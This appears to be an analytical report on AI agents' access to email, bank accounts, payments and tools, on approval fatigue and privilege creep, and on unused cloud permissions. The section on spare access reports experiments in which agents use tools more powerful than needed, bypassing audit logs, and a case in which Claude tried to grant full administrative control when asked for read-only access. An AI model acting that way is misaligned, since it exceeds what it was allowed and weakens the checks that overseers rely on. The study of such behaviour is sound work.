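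Google already stores its users' mail, so connecting it to Gemini takes less effort. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes an optional feature that links Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search with a single tap. Gemini Spark, an agent for longer and recurring tasks, can search, draft, forward and reply to email, and can move or cancel meetings. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* says that Spark is designed to ask before it sends a message, modifies data or buys something. The page warns that users may be unable to stop a mistake if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

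Refusing to connect an app doesn't necessarily keep an agent out of it. With auto browse, Gemini can operate the user's own Chrome browser, and according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, it can use websites whose apps the user never connected to Gemini. Spark can also work in a remote browser, where it keeps cookies containing sign-in details for later sessions. These cookies act as standing permission until the website ends the session or someone deletes the data.

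Other browser agents offer similar access with different safeguards. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise such agents by their behaviour, lists Claude for Chrome, OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus among the most prominent. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it blocked financial websites and had the agent ask before making purchases. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet carries on without approval once started, while ChatGPT Agent stops for approval of sensitive operations. In Michael and Roesner's later test, opening Gmail evidently didn't count as a sensitive operation.

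### Bank data and payments

OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets people in the United States link their bank accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and their credit reports through the credit bureau Experian. ChatGPT can then analyse their spending, debts and investments, but it can't pay bills, move money or trade. Quartz (2026) reported that at launch it couldn't see full account numbers either. The feature started on 15 May 2026 as a preview for Pro subscribers, and free users had it by December.

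Trading requires a separate plugin from a financial provider. The user has to confirm each trade on a screen that the provider controls, and OpenAI states that "a saved app permission is not standing permission to trade". The provider's confirmation screen is a stronger safeguard than ChatGPT's own prompts, because a fault at OpenAI alone should not be enough to complete a trade.

Google has gone further with payments. On 17 November 2026, it made Gemini's task mode free in six countries, five weeks after introducing it for paying subscribers, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). In its announcement, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026), Google also promised new features that would start in the United States. *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes how a purchase works.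 Gemini fills in the order and checks out through Google Pay, using a digital token on supported cards. The user can set a spending cap beforehand, and Gemini is designed to pause before it clicks "Buy".

Shopping through Gemini is also spreading in other forms. Canadians can buy from lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart and some Shopify merchants inside the Gemini app (Quintet, 2026, *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada*). On some Pixel and Galaxy phones in Britain, India and Japan, Gemini can operate food-delivery and ride apps up to the point where the user confirms the order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people*).

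A spending cap limits one person's loss in a way that no Gmail scope can, but it doesn't limit the total loss across users. If a million users each set a $200 cap, a single fault that triggered a purchase on every account could cost up to $200 million. Card purchase protections would let some users recover their money.

Google could change Gemini's pause before "Buy", since the protocol Gemini uses for purchases already allows an agent to pay with nobody present. This is the Agent Payments Protocol, an open framework in which signed "mandates" record what the user has authorised. According to Momentic's *Google announces the Agent Payments Protocol*, a normal purchase needs one mandate to start shopping and another to approve the final cart, but a user can also authorise a purchase in advance, such as buying tickets as soon as they go on sale.

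An agent may also fail to pause for approval. Google warns that Gemini in Chrome might complete a purchase without permission, and tells users they are responsible for its mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

### Who uses a browser agent, and on which sites

The most detailed public data on what people do with such agents come from Comet. Yang, Yonack and colleagues analysed its desktop use between 9 July and 22 October 2025 in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025). Their adoption data covered millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. To find out what people used the agent for, they used software to classify every agentic query from a random sample of 100,000 agent users. A query counted as agentic if the agent took control of the browser or acted in an outside application, but not if it only searched the web.

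Use was higher in richer countries and in jobs done mostly on a computer. People in digital technology made up 28% of those who tried the agent, and marketing and sales workers' share of agentic queries was about 1.5 times their share of users. Personal tasks accounted for 55% of agentic queries, professional tasks for 30% and education for 16%.

Early users made a disproportionate share of agentic queries. The group that got access in July made up 4% of users but made 19% of agentic queries, while the group that got access in October made up 67% of users and made 33% of queries. The average July user made nine times as many agentic queries as the average October user, but much of that gap may be because the July group had 15 weeks to make them and the October group had only three.

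The agent worked most often in Google Docs and its sister products, which accounted for 12% of agentic queries. Email services had 11%, LinkedIn 9%, YouTube 7% and Amazon 3%. Within email management, Gmail had 70% of queries and Microsoft's Outlook about 14%, which gives an HHI of about 0.51, roughly what two services of equal size would produce. This HHI measures concentration among the services that agents access, which AI companies' market shares don't measure.

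People mostly asked the agent to find and prepare things. The next table shows how often selected tasks appeared.

| Task | Share of agentic queries |
|---|---|
| Search or filter emails | 2.81% |
| Write or edit emails | 1.88% |
| Delete emails or unsubscribe | 1.75% |
| Send emails | 0.55% |
| Add goods to a shopping cart | 1.77% |
| Book flights or other transport | 0.26% |
| Summarise or analyse banking information | 0.26% |
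| Buy services | 0.21% |
| Buy or sell stocks | 0.18% |

Yang and colleagues' list of tasks omits buying goods because it includes only tasks that appear in more than 5% of the queries in their category. Goods shopping made up 8.9% of agentic queries, so purchases of goods can't have exceeded about 0.45% of all agentic queries. Adding the published figures for services, travel, restaurants and stocks gives a ceiling of about 1.3% for all purchases, bookings and trades combined. Filling a cart was more common than that, which suggests many people let the agent shop and then made the payment themselves.

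The smallest percentages are uncertain because the classifier matched only 81% of 1,000 reference labels, so misclassified queries could make up much of a category as small as stock trading. Five of the six authors worked for Perplexity, which also supplied the data. PPC Land raises the same concern about Perplexity's involvement in a later paper by an overlapping group, which found that the company's newer paid agent outperformed its older free assistant. The Comet study also excludes business customers and predates ChatGPT's bank connections and Gemini's free task mode. Its figures are best treated as a record of what early users did before payment tools became common.

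These figures also understate access. A person who used Comet once, to compare headphones, may have been signed in to their email and bank in the same browser. The study would record one shopping query, although the agent could also have entered the email and bank accounts.

### User totals and connected accounts

Rijo reports that the Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, and Google describes the free task mode as available to hundreds of millions of people. Neither figure counts people who have connected a mailbox or let Gemini buy something. Robinson (2026), Plaid's chief technology officer, wrote in *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance* that over 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about personal finance. That figure can't be a count of linked accounts, because Robinson published it on the day the bank connection launched.

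Most companies don't publish how many accounts users have connected. Yang and colleagues left the number of people who had tried Comet's agent off their charts, so even the share of Comet users who had tried it is unknown. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, also notes that there is little evidence on which environments agents enter. An assistant with a billion users could enter 20 million mailboxes if 2% of users have connected one, and 200 million if 20% have. A forecast that starts from user totals has the same tenfold uncertainty.

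People who have more capable agents also vary widely in how much they use them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding and work agent Codex, finds that individual users have often integrated it into their work only to a limited extent. The paper treats OpenAI's own staff, who face no limits on use, as a possible preview of future use, but their behaviour is a poor guide to how many households will connect a bank account to an agent.

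Polls could help narrow the range if they asked about specific kinds of access rather than AI in general. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how much they would let AI assist with day-to-day activities, and 73% said at least a little. Someone could give that answer and still refuse to let an agent read their email or use their card. A more useful poll would ask separately whether people would let an agent read their email, send email, and spend up to a stated amount, and whether they had already allowed each one.

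### The precedent of bank-data aggregators

People have delegated access to their bank accounts before. Budgeting apps needed their users' transactions, but most banks offered no way to share them, so the apps relied on companies called aggregators, of which Plaid became the best known. Users typed their bank username and password into the aggregator's form, and its software logged in as the customer and copied the data from the bank's pages, a practice known as screen scraping. The budgeting app only needed to read the data, but the password often allowed whoever held it to make payments too. An agent in a logged-in browser today has much the same unneeded access.

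Banks and aggregators later moved many of these connections to tokens, which customers can limit to the accounts they choose. The change took years and appears incomplete. OpenAI advises people whose bank connection fails to re-enter their details in Plaid without a password manager, and warns that Plaid may treat usernames and passwords as case-sensitive even where the bank does not. This suggests that some banks still don't use tokens. ChatGPT's new connection to Apple's iCloud Mail also relies on a password, but one that Apple issues for a single app.

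The aggregators' business favoured a few large firms because connections to thousands of banks are expensive to build and maintain, and an app can get them all by signing up with one large aggregator. Plaid now connects more than 12,000 financial institutions to over 9,000 apps and services. When the US Department of Justice sued in November 2020 to stop the card company Visa from buying Plaid, it said in its complaint that Plaid could reach more than 200 million consumer bank accounts. Visa abandoned the purchase two months later.

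By November 2025, according to its own figures, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had signed new contracts with aggregators that made more than 95% of the data requests to its systems, including Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya. If those four alone accounted for the 95%, the concentration of access to JPMorgan's data, measured by the HHI, was at least 0.23, and higher if Plaid's share was much larger than the others'.

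The banks had pushed back well before then. In 2019 a security change at PNC, another large American bank, cut off customers who used Plaid to link their accounts to payment apps such as Venmo. In July 2025 JPMorgan told aggregators that it would charge them for data. According to an internal memo reported by CNBC, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June, and only 13% were for transactions that a customer had started. JPMorgan had reason to stress this figure because it wanted to charge fees, but the figure fits how standing permissions work. Plaid agreed to pay that September. A federal rule from October 2024 would have prohibited such charges, but the regulator that wrote it began reconsidering it in 2025.

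Parts of this history apply to agents. Users again started by granting broad access because it was convenient, and narrower tokens are replacing it unevenly. An intermediary can become a shared dependency that few of its users notice, as Plaid would if several competing assistants reached bank accounts through it. The companies that hold the accounts can also charge for access or restrict it, and some websites have begun to resist agents. Amazon, for example, threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself.

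The precedent fits less well where agents can act. Aggregators have mostly read data, so their typical failure is a leak. An agent with a payment tool can also spend the money, and hidden instructions can redirect it, which they can't do to an aggregator's software. MCP may also weaken the economic case for a dominant intermediary, because a service that offers one MCP server can connect to many assistants without going through an aggregator.

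Plaid and the banks were separate companies with opposing interests, so the banks had a reason to limit what Plaid could take. Google, by contrast, owns the assistant, the mailbox, the browser, the password manager and the wallet. No outside bank or aggregator controls Gemini's access to a Gmail account, and when Gemini pays with Google Pay, the card networks and the merchant are the main outside parties that can refuse the payment.

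## Why permissions widen with use

An agent's access tends to grow after the user first grants it. A user connects one account with narrow permissions, tires of approving each action, and switches to a setting that requires fewer approvals. The user also connects new tools for new tasks and seldom disconnects the old ones. Security staff call this gradual build-up of permissions "privilege creep" when it happens with employees' accounts.

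*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that works with GitHub. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. If the user signs in with one of GitHub's older, broad access tokens, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can enter. A narrow token would be enough for the summary, but the next task, fixing a failing build, requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository. The broad token avoids the interruption that a narrow one would cause each time.

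### The first grant

People seem to start cautiously when asked to set rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment with 113 people who had no software background. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

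Participants were less cautious when they then supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. In the rule-setting group, 148 of these excessive actions went ahead, and participants approved 133 of them by hand. With four rules each, the group must have had 35 members, and so 245 chances to stop an excessive action. It stopped about 40%. People who had set no rules and approved every action individually stopped about 20 percentage points more. Yan compared whole designs, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. The simulation also put nobody's real money or mail at risk.

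Software practitioners also say they are careful at first. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Most were comfortable with limited, low-risk access but more reluctant about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. How closely they checked a request also depended on time pressure and their trust in the agent, both of which can change while the risk stays the same.

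An agent's first grant of access is often narrow only because the agent has to ask before acting. The permissions themselves may be broad from the start, as with ChatGPT's Gmail token. When a user later relaxes the approval setting, the agent gains no new permissions, but it can use all its existing ones without anyone checking.

### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They evidently read some requests, because they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

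A controlled test provides more direct evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval, but the drop within sessions is hard to explain without some loss of attention.

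Many prompts are also difficult to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 user reports, and in 31 of them the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports are not a random sample of users, so they are better evidence of why people turn prompts off than of how many do.

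Products can make the problem worse by treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues advise against this because someone who has clicked "yes" twenty times may be tired of the question.

### How Claude Code users change their settings

The most detailed data on this step come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude Code act without asking permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The increase was gradual, and Anthropic interprets it as users steadily coming to trust the product more. Anthropic adds that everyone started on manual approval, so part of the increase may come from people changing a default that never suited them.

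The increase may also reflect which users reach high session counts. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning, while lighter users drop out of the comparison before 750 sessions. The share could therefore double even if no one changed their habits. Following the same people over time would show how much of the increase comes from experience.

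Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch between Claude starting work and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. They let it work and step in when something goes wrong, whereas new users check each action beforehand and so have less need to interrupt.

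This interpretation is reasonable, but people's reasons for interrupting suggest they were mostly watching the quality of the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Others wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about access the agent shouldn't have used. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And an interruption stops the current action but leaves the agent's permissions in place.

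Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. More experience with an agent therefore need not lead to more intervention. The decline per session is compatible with the rise in interruptions, which was measured per turn and among different users.

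The longest turns that Claude Code worked without stopping (the 99.9th percentile) also grew, from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January, though the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across several model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

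By June 2026, permissive settings were common. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing Claude Code to run certain shell commands without asking. Of all active command-line users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. So almost everyone with a rule had given the agent nearly general permission. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts off.

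Anthropic then changed the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. From 14 August 2026, an automated check replaced user approval of each action. In late October, Anthropic extended this to most of its Claude apps, while Enterprise administrators were due to get notice before any change. Auto-approval rates from before and after August are therefore not comparable. A single provider can also change the approval practice of every user who has never touched the setting, so some of the 70% in Illumio's survey who reported dropping a human approval may only have accepted a new default.

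### A million tool calls

Anthropic looked beyond its own coding product by sampling 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. It estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human was involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

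Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data. In manual checks, it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. Some of the riskiest calls appear to be security tests.

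The 0.8% is a share of calls, so it can understate how many jobs include an irreversible action. Software development accounts for nearly half of the calls, and a coding agent may make hundreds of small edits in one job. If an agent edits 200 files and then emails a customer, only one of its 201 calls (0.5%) is irreversible, but the job still includes an action that nobody can undo. Even at 0.8%, the sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions.

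Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that harder tasks may come from experienced users. Under either explanation, agents would get more freedom as people give them larger jobs, even if nobody's attitude to risk changes.

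All of this evidence comes from one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, and most of it concerns programming. A programmer can run the agent's code to see whether it works, but checking a legal filing or a medical record can take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic therefore expects that users in such fields may hand over control more slowly or in a different way.

### Adding tools

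Permissions widen partly because agents ask for more access. Anthropic reports that 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. How often users agreed is unknown, but each time they did, the agent's access widened.

The largest dataset on available tools comes from the UK AI Security Institute. For *How are AI agents used?*, it searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. It removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were documentation or unrelated code, leaving 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted these into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and tools that take actions. Human checkers agreed with the model on 81% of a sample.

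The Institute then looked up monthly downloads in the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. It could match 3,854 of the servers, which offered 42,498 tools.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies' servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
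| Published tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

The Institute's online summary of the study gives 24% as the first series' starting value, but the difference is small compared with the rise. Action tools make up only 36% of the tools developers have published, so the shift comes largely from what people choose to download. The projection to 2028 covers how long this shift can continue.

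General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run arbitrary code, account for much of the growth in action tools. About 94% of general-purpose server downloads included some ability to act. One browser tool can replace separate shopping, banking and email tools, so an agent's access can grow a great deal while the number of connected tools stays the same.

The number of payment servers rose about 34-fold in 13 months, roughly in line with the 36-fold rise in published tools overall, so there is no sign that developers turned to payments faster than to other uses. The Institute did find more action tools for high-stakes financial occupations than the pattern in other occupations would predict. Many of the new payment tools also handle cryptocurrency, where transfers can be impossible to reverse.

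Servers that the Institute classed as official, meaning a registered company such as PayPal, Stripe or Google publishes them, offer fewer than 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads (58%). This suggests that use gathers around established companies. These figures aren't enough to calculate a concentration index, because the 45 million downloads could be spread across hundreds of companies or belong mostly to a handful.

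### Why downloads are not calls

Download counts show how often a server was installed, but not whether an agent ever called its tools. A coding agent that sets up a new virtual machine for every job may download the same browser tool a hundred times in a week, while someone who installs an email server once and uses it every day for a year adds a single download. Remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots need no download, so the counts leave out most of the consumer access that ChatGPT and similar assistants have. The Institute itself warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

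Download counts also cover whole servers, so the Institute had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. A server with nine reading tools and one that deletes files would therefore count as 10% action, however often its users delete files. Even an accurate count of installations would not measure permissions, because a payment tool can't move money until someone gives it credentials.

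To check the download figures, the Institute compared them with Smithery's records of actual use. IT tools made up 90% of downloads and 80% of uses, so software work dominates both measures, although downloads overstate its share somewhat.

The figures also don't track individual users. The Institute recorded each server's tools only once, so the rise in action tools reflects a change in which servers people download. Existing users may have added action tools to agents that could previously only read. Or new users may have started with action tools, which would make the average agent more powerful without widening any single agent's access. Only the first case would be privilege creep, though both would increase agents' total access.

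### What agents do with spare access

An agent with more access than it needs may not use the excess. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do, using 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task required, and any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the user wanted to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The ordinary tools made the change through the human-resources system, with its checks and audit log, while one of the powerful tools wrote directly to the database.

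The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a maintenance notice. The researchers counted how often a model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made agents much more likely to choose a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 did so immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

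Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models in October. The over-privileged rate exceeded 30% on three of them, all Qwen models. Depending on the model, agents chose a powerful tool first in only 0.2% to 12.9% of scenarios. On the two smaller Qwen models, the over-privileged rate was 57% and 63% with errors, and 8% and 6% without them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original experiment and 12.9% in the new run, so any single model's score needs caution.

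The standard count may understate the problem. It excludes cases where a model uses a powerful tool after trying each ordinary tool once, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. By that count, Kimi K2.5 overreached in 18% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overreached on either measure, mostly because it stopped and reported the errors, and it completed only 20% of the tasks. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues labelled each tool's privilege level and told the model to use the least privilege it needed, the share of tasks that the largest Qwen model completed without a powerful tool rose from 19% to 51%.

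These rates don't show how often agents overreach in real use. Every scenario gave the agent more power than it needed and included temporary errors, and newer Claude and GPT models have since come out. The models also couldn't obtain new permissions, so the experiments measured only how they used the ones they had. The results still bear on privilege creep, because an agent may start using a spare permission the first time an ordinary tool fails. An administrator who later removes only the permissions the agent has never used would then leave that one in place.

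An agent that manages other accounts can also grant excessive permissions. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The company's automated check blocked the change.

### Permissions that nobody withdraws

The evidence is weakest for the last step, because none of the studies above measures how often people withdraw an agent's permissions. It is plausible that they seldom do, because a missing permission stops the work and gets noticed, while an unneeded one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa likewise argue that excess authority persists because most of its holders never use it.

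Product design can also preserve old permissions, as Michael and Roesner found with Claude Cowork's folders. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default mode, it made the new default ignore users' broadest shell rules but left those rules in the settings files. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

The rate of withdrawal matters a great deal in the long run. Suppose a user adds *a* permissions a month and removes a fraction *r* of those in force. The total settles where additions equal removals:

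permissions in force = *a* / *r*

If an agent gains two permissions a month, its total levels off at 10 when the user removes 20% of them each month, and at 100 when the user removes 2%. If the user never removes any, the total grows without limit. After the first year, however, the three totals are only about 9, 22 and 24. It would therefore be hard to tell from a year of data on additions and totals whether a user removes very few permissions or none, and agents have not been in wide use for much longer than a year.

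### Which steps are measured

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious first rules | Yan's experiment | Measured in a simulation |
| Less attention to repeated prompts | Anthropic's test with paid testers | Measured for coding |
| Wider approval settings | Anthropic's data on Claude Code | Measured across users, inferred for individuals |
| More tools that can act | Downloads in *How are AI agents used?* | Measured for downloads, inferred for permissions |
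| Use of unnecessary power | Yang, Bu and colleagues' scenarios | Measured in simulations |
| No withdrawal | Product behaviour and the argument above | Inferred |

The full sequence is also an inference, because each study covers different people and usually only one step. Forecasters can be fairly confident that agents are gaining more freedom to act, but they have no measurement of how fast a typical user's permissions accumulate. The fastest recorded change came from a provider's new default, which suggests that forecasters should track the decisions of a few large providers as closely as the habits of their users.

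## What cloud permissions suggest about unused access

AI agents are too new to show what happens over many years to permissions that nobody withdraws, but cloud computing has a longer record. A firm that rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google gives each employee and program using the service an identity, which is an account with its own permissions. The service logs what each identity does, so an analyst can compare the permissions an identity holds with the ones it uses. Security companies have published such comparisons since 2021 and have consistently found that identities use far fewer permissions than they hold.

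### How unused permissions build up

A cloud permission allows an action, such as deleting a file, on a resource, such as one storage folder. The Microsoft catalogue used in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (Parisel, 2025) lists 15,481 possible actions in the Azure cloud. Picking out the few that a program needs is slow, so developers often use wildcards, patterns that cover many actions or resources at once. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) analysed 789 open-source applications written for Amazon's cloud and found wildcards for actions in 23% and wildcards for resources in 80%. A wildcard for actions also covers any matching action Amazon adds later, so an application's access can grow without anyone granting it more.

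Ready-made roles are often too broad as well. Azure's Contributor role, for example, lets its holder delete resources that a business depends on. The cloud provider can also change a ready-made policy for everyone who uses it. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally gave its support service permission to read customers' stored files, when it had meant to let the service see only descriptions of them.

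Firms also reuse roles. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2022) describes how administrators group employees to keep the number of policies manageable. Each member then gets access to everything that anyone in the group needs. When employees later change teams, administrators rarely update the policies. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) describes a similar problem at firms that use the same roles for test and live systems.

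More than 85% of the organisations that Microsoft assessed on Azure still had over-permissioned accounts from finished projects. Unlike an employee, a program usually has no leaving date that would prompt someone to close its account. Developers may also have written the program's credentials into other code, which makes the account risky to delete.

As with agents, a spare permission causes no visible problem, but removing a needed one stops work. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested software that removes the permissions a role's activity log doesn't support, using 11 real roles at Amazon. When the software had only the first 10% of one role's log, the trimmed policy allowed 62% of that role's requests. With half of each log, the trimmed policies allowed every request for all 11 roles. But the logs covered only three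 months, so the test couldn't show whether a job that runs once a year would still work.

### The published figures

CloudKnox, which sold software for removing unused permissions, published the first set of figures in April 2021 after assessing more than 150 organisations. It found that over 95% of identities on Amazon's cloud used less than 2% of their permissions. Microsoft bought CloudKnox later that year and published its own report, which gave a looser figure for all the main clouds combined.

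These two reports probably describe the same assessments, so they are best treated as one observation. Both cover more than 150 organisations, and several of their minor findings are identical, including the 85% with leftover project accounts.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) drew on more than 500 risk assessments and reported that 1% of permissions were in use. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024), which covered customers of the company's permissions product, Entra Permissions Management, put the figure at 2%.

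| Report | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CloudKnox, April 2021 | Over 150 organisations | Over 95% of identities on Amazon's cloud used less than 2% of their permissions |
| Microsoft, 2021 | Over 150 organisations | Over 90% of identities used less than 5% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Identities used 1% of their permissions |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities | Identities used 2% in 2023 |

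Most of these identities belong to software. Microsoft reported in 2023 that machine identities outnumbered people ten to one, double the ratio in 2021. The 2024 report repeats the ten-to-one ratio, but its totals are 174.3 million machine identities and 34.5 million human ones, or about five to one. The difference might arise because Microsoft averaged each firm's ratio, since it found 50 machine identities per person at small and medium-sized businesses.

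Other companies' ratios are higher. Veza's *2026 State of Identity & Access Report* gives 17 to one. Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of more than 2,900 security decision-makers, gives 109 to one and counts AI agents as machines. The samples and definitions differ too much to calculate a growth rate from these ratios.

### Has the gap grown?

Microsoft's figures don't establish its 2023 claim that the gap between permissions granted and permissions used had increased. The 2021 reports gave the share of identities below a usage threshold, whereas the 2023 report gave an overall percentage of permissions used. If 95% of identities used less than 2% of their permissions in 2021, typical use could already have been 1%.

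Sysdig, another security company, reported a trend opposite to Microsoft's. Its *2023 Cloud‑Native Security and Usage Report* found that 90% of granted permissions went unused. A year later, Sysdig reported that only 2% were in use and concluded that the problem had worsened. Microsoft's figure for permissions in use rose from 1% to 2% between its reports of the same two years, although rounding could account for much of that increase.

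The share of machine identities that were inactive is also hard to interpret. Microsoft put it at over 40% in 2021, over 80% in 2023 and 40% in 2024. Microsoft says its own product helped cause the fall, but a change in which customers it assessed could explain both the rise and the fall.

Cloud services also kept adding permissions, from about 40,000 in Microsoft's 2022 count to 51,000 in 2023. An administrator who had all of them and kept using the same 800 would have gone from using 2% of their permissions to 1.6%. This matters because over half of the identities in Microsoft's data had access to everything. The published share of permissions used rose that year, so new permissions can't explain the increase, but they do make the two percentages less comparable.

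A few very broad grants can also dominate an overall percentage. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample, the 23% of applications with action wildcards held 98% of the permissions. They averaged 2,878 permissions each, compared with 15 for the other applications. Across the whole sample, applications needed only 0.35% of the permissions they held, but the medians were much closer, at nine held and one needed. These estimates come from reading code, which can miss permissions that an application needs.

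The share of access in use also depends on the unit of measurement. Kazdagli and colleagues studied eight companies and looked at which data stores people and programs could enter, instead of counting each action separately. Granted access was between 1.4 and 29.9 times the access in use, so the share in use ranged from about 3% to 70%.

The gap between permissions granted and permissions used stayed wide even while companies were selling tools to close it. Even among customers of Microsoft's product, 98% of permissions went unused. The product may still have helped, since customers who had used it since 2022 improved by 21 points on Microsoft's index of excess permissions. AWS (2024) added a feature to its Access Analyzer tool that recommends a trimmed policy based on what an identity has done.

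Microsoft stopped selling its product to new customers in spring 2025 and retired it on 1 November (Dadzie, 2025, *Important change announcement*). Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, inferred from the lack of a direct replacement that few customers had adopted the product. This is only an inference, and Microsoft kept some of the features in another product. But it fits the incentives, because someone still has to accept the risk of breaking something when a tool recommends removing permissions.

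### Permissions that workers never touch

The cloud figures mostly concern infrastructure and the programs that run on it. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with the data-security company Cyera, covers the applications that office workers use. It analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, an average of 1,500 each, and found that 96% went unused over 90 days. This figure understates unused access, because a worker who has permission to read documents and opens just one counts as using that permission fully.

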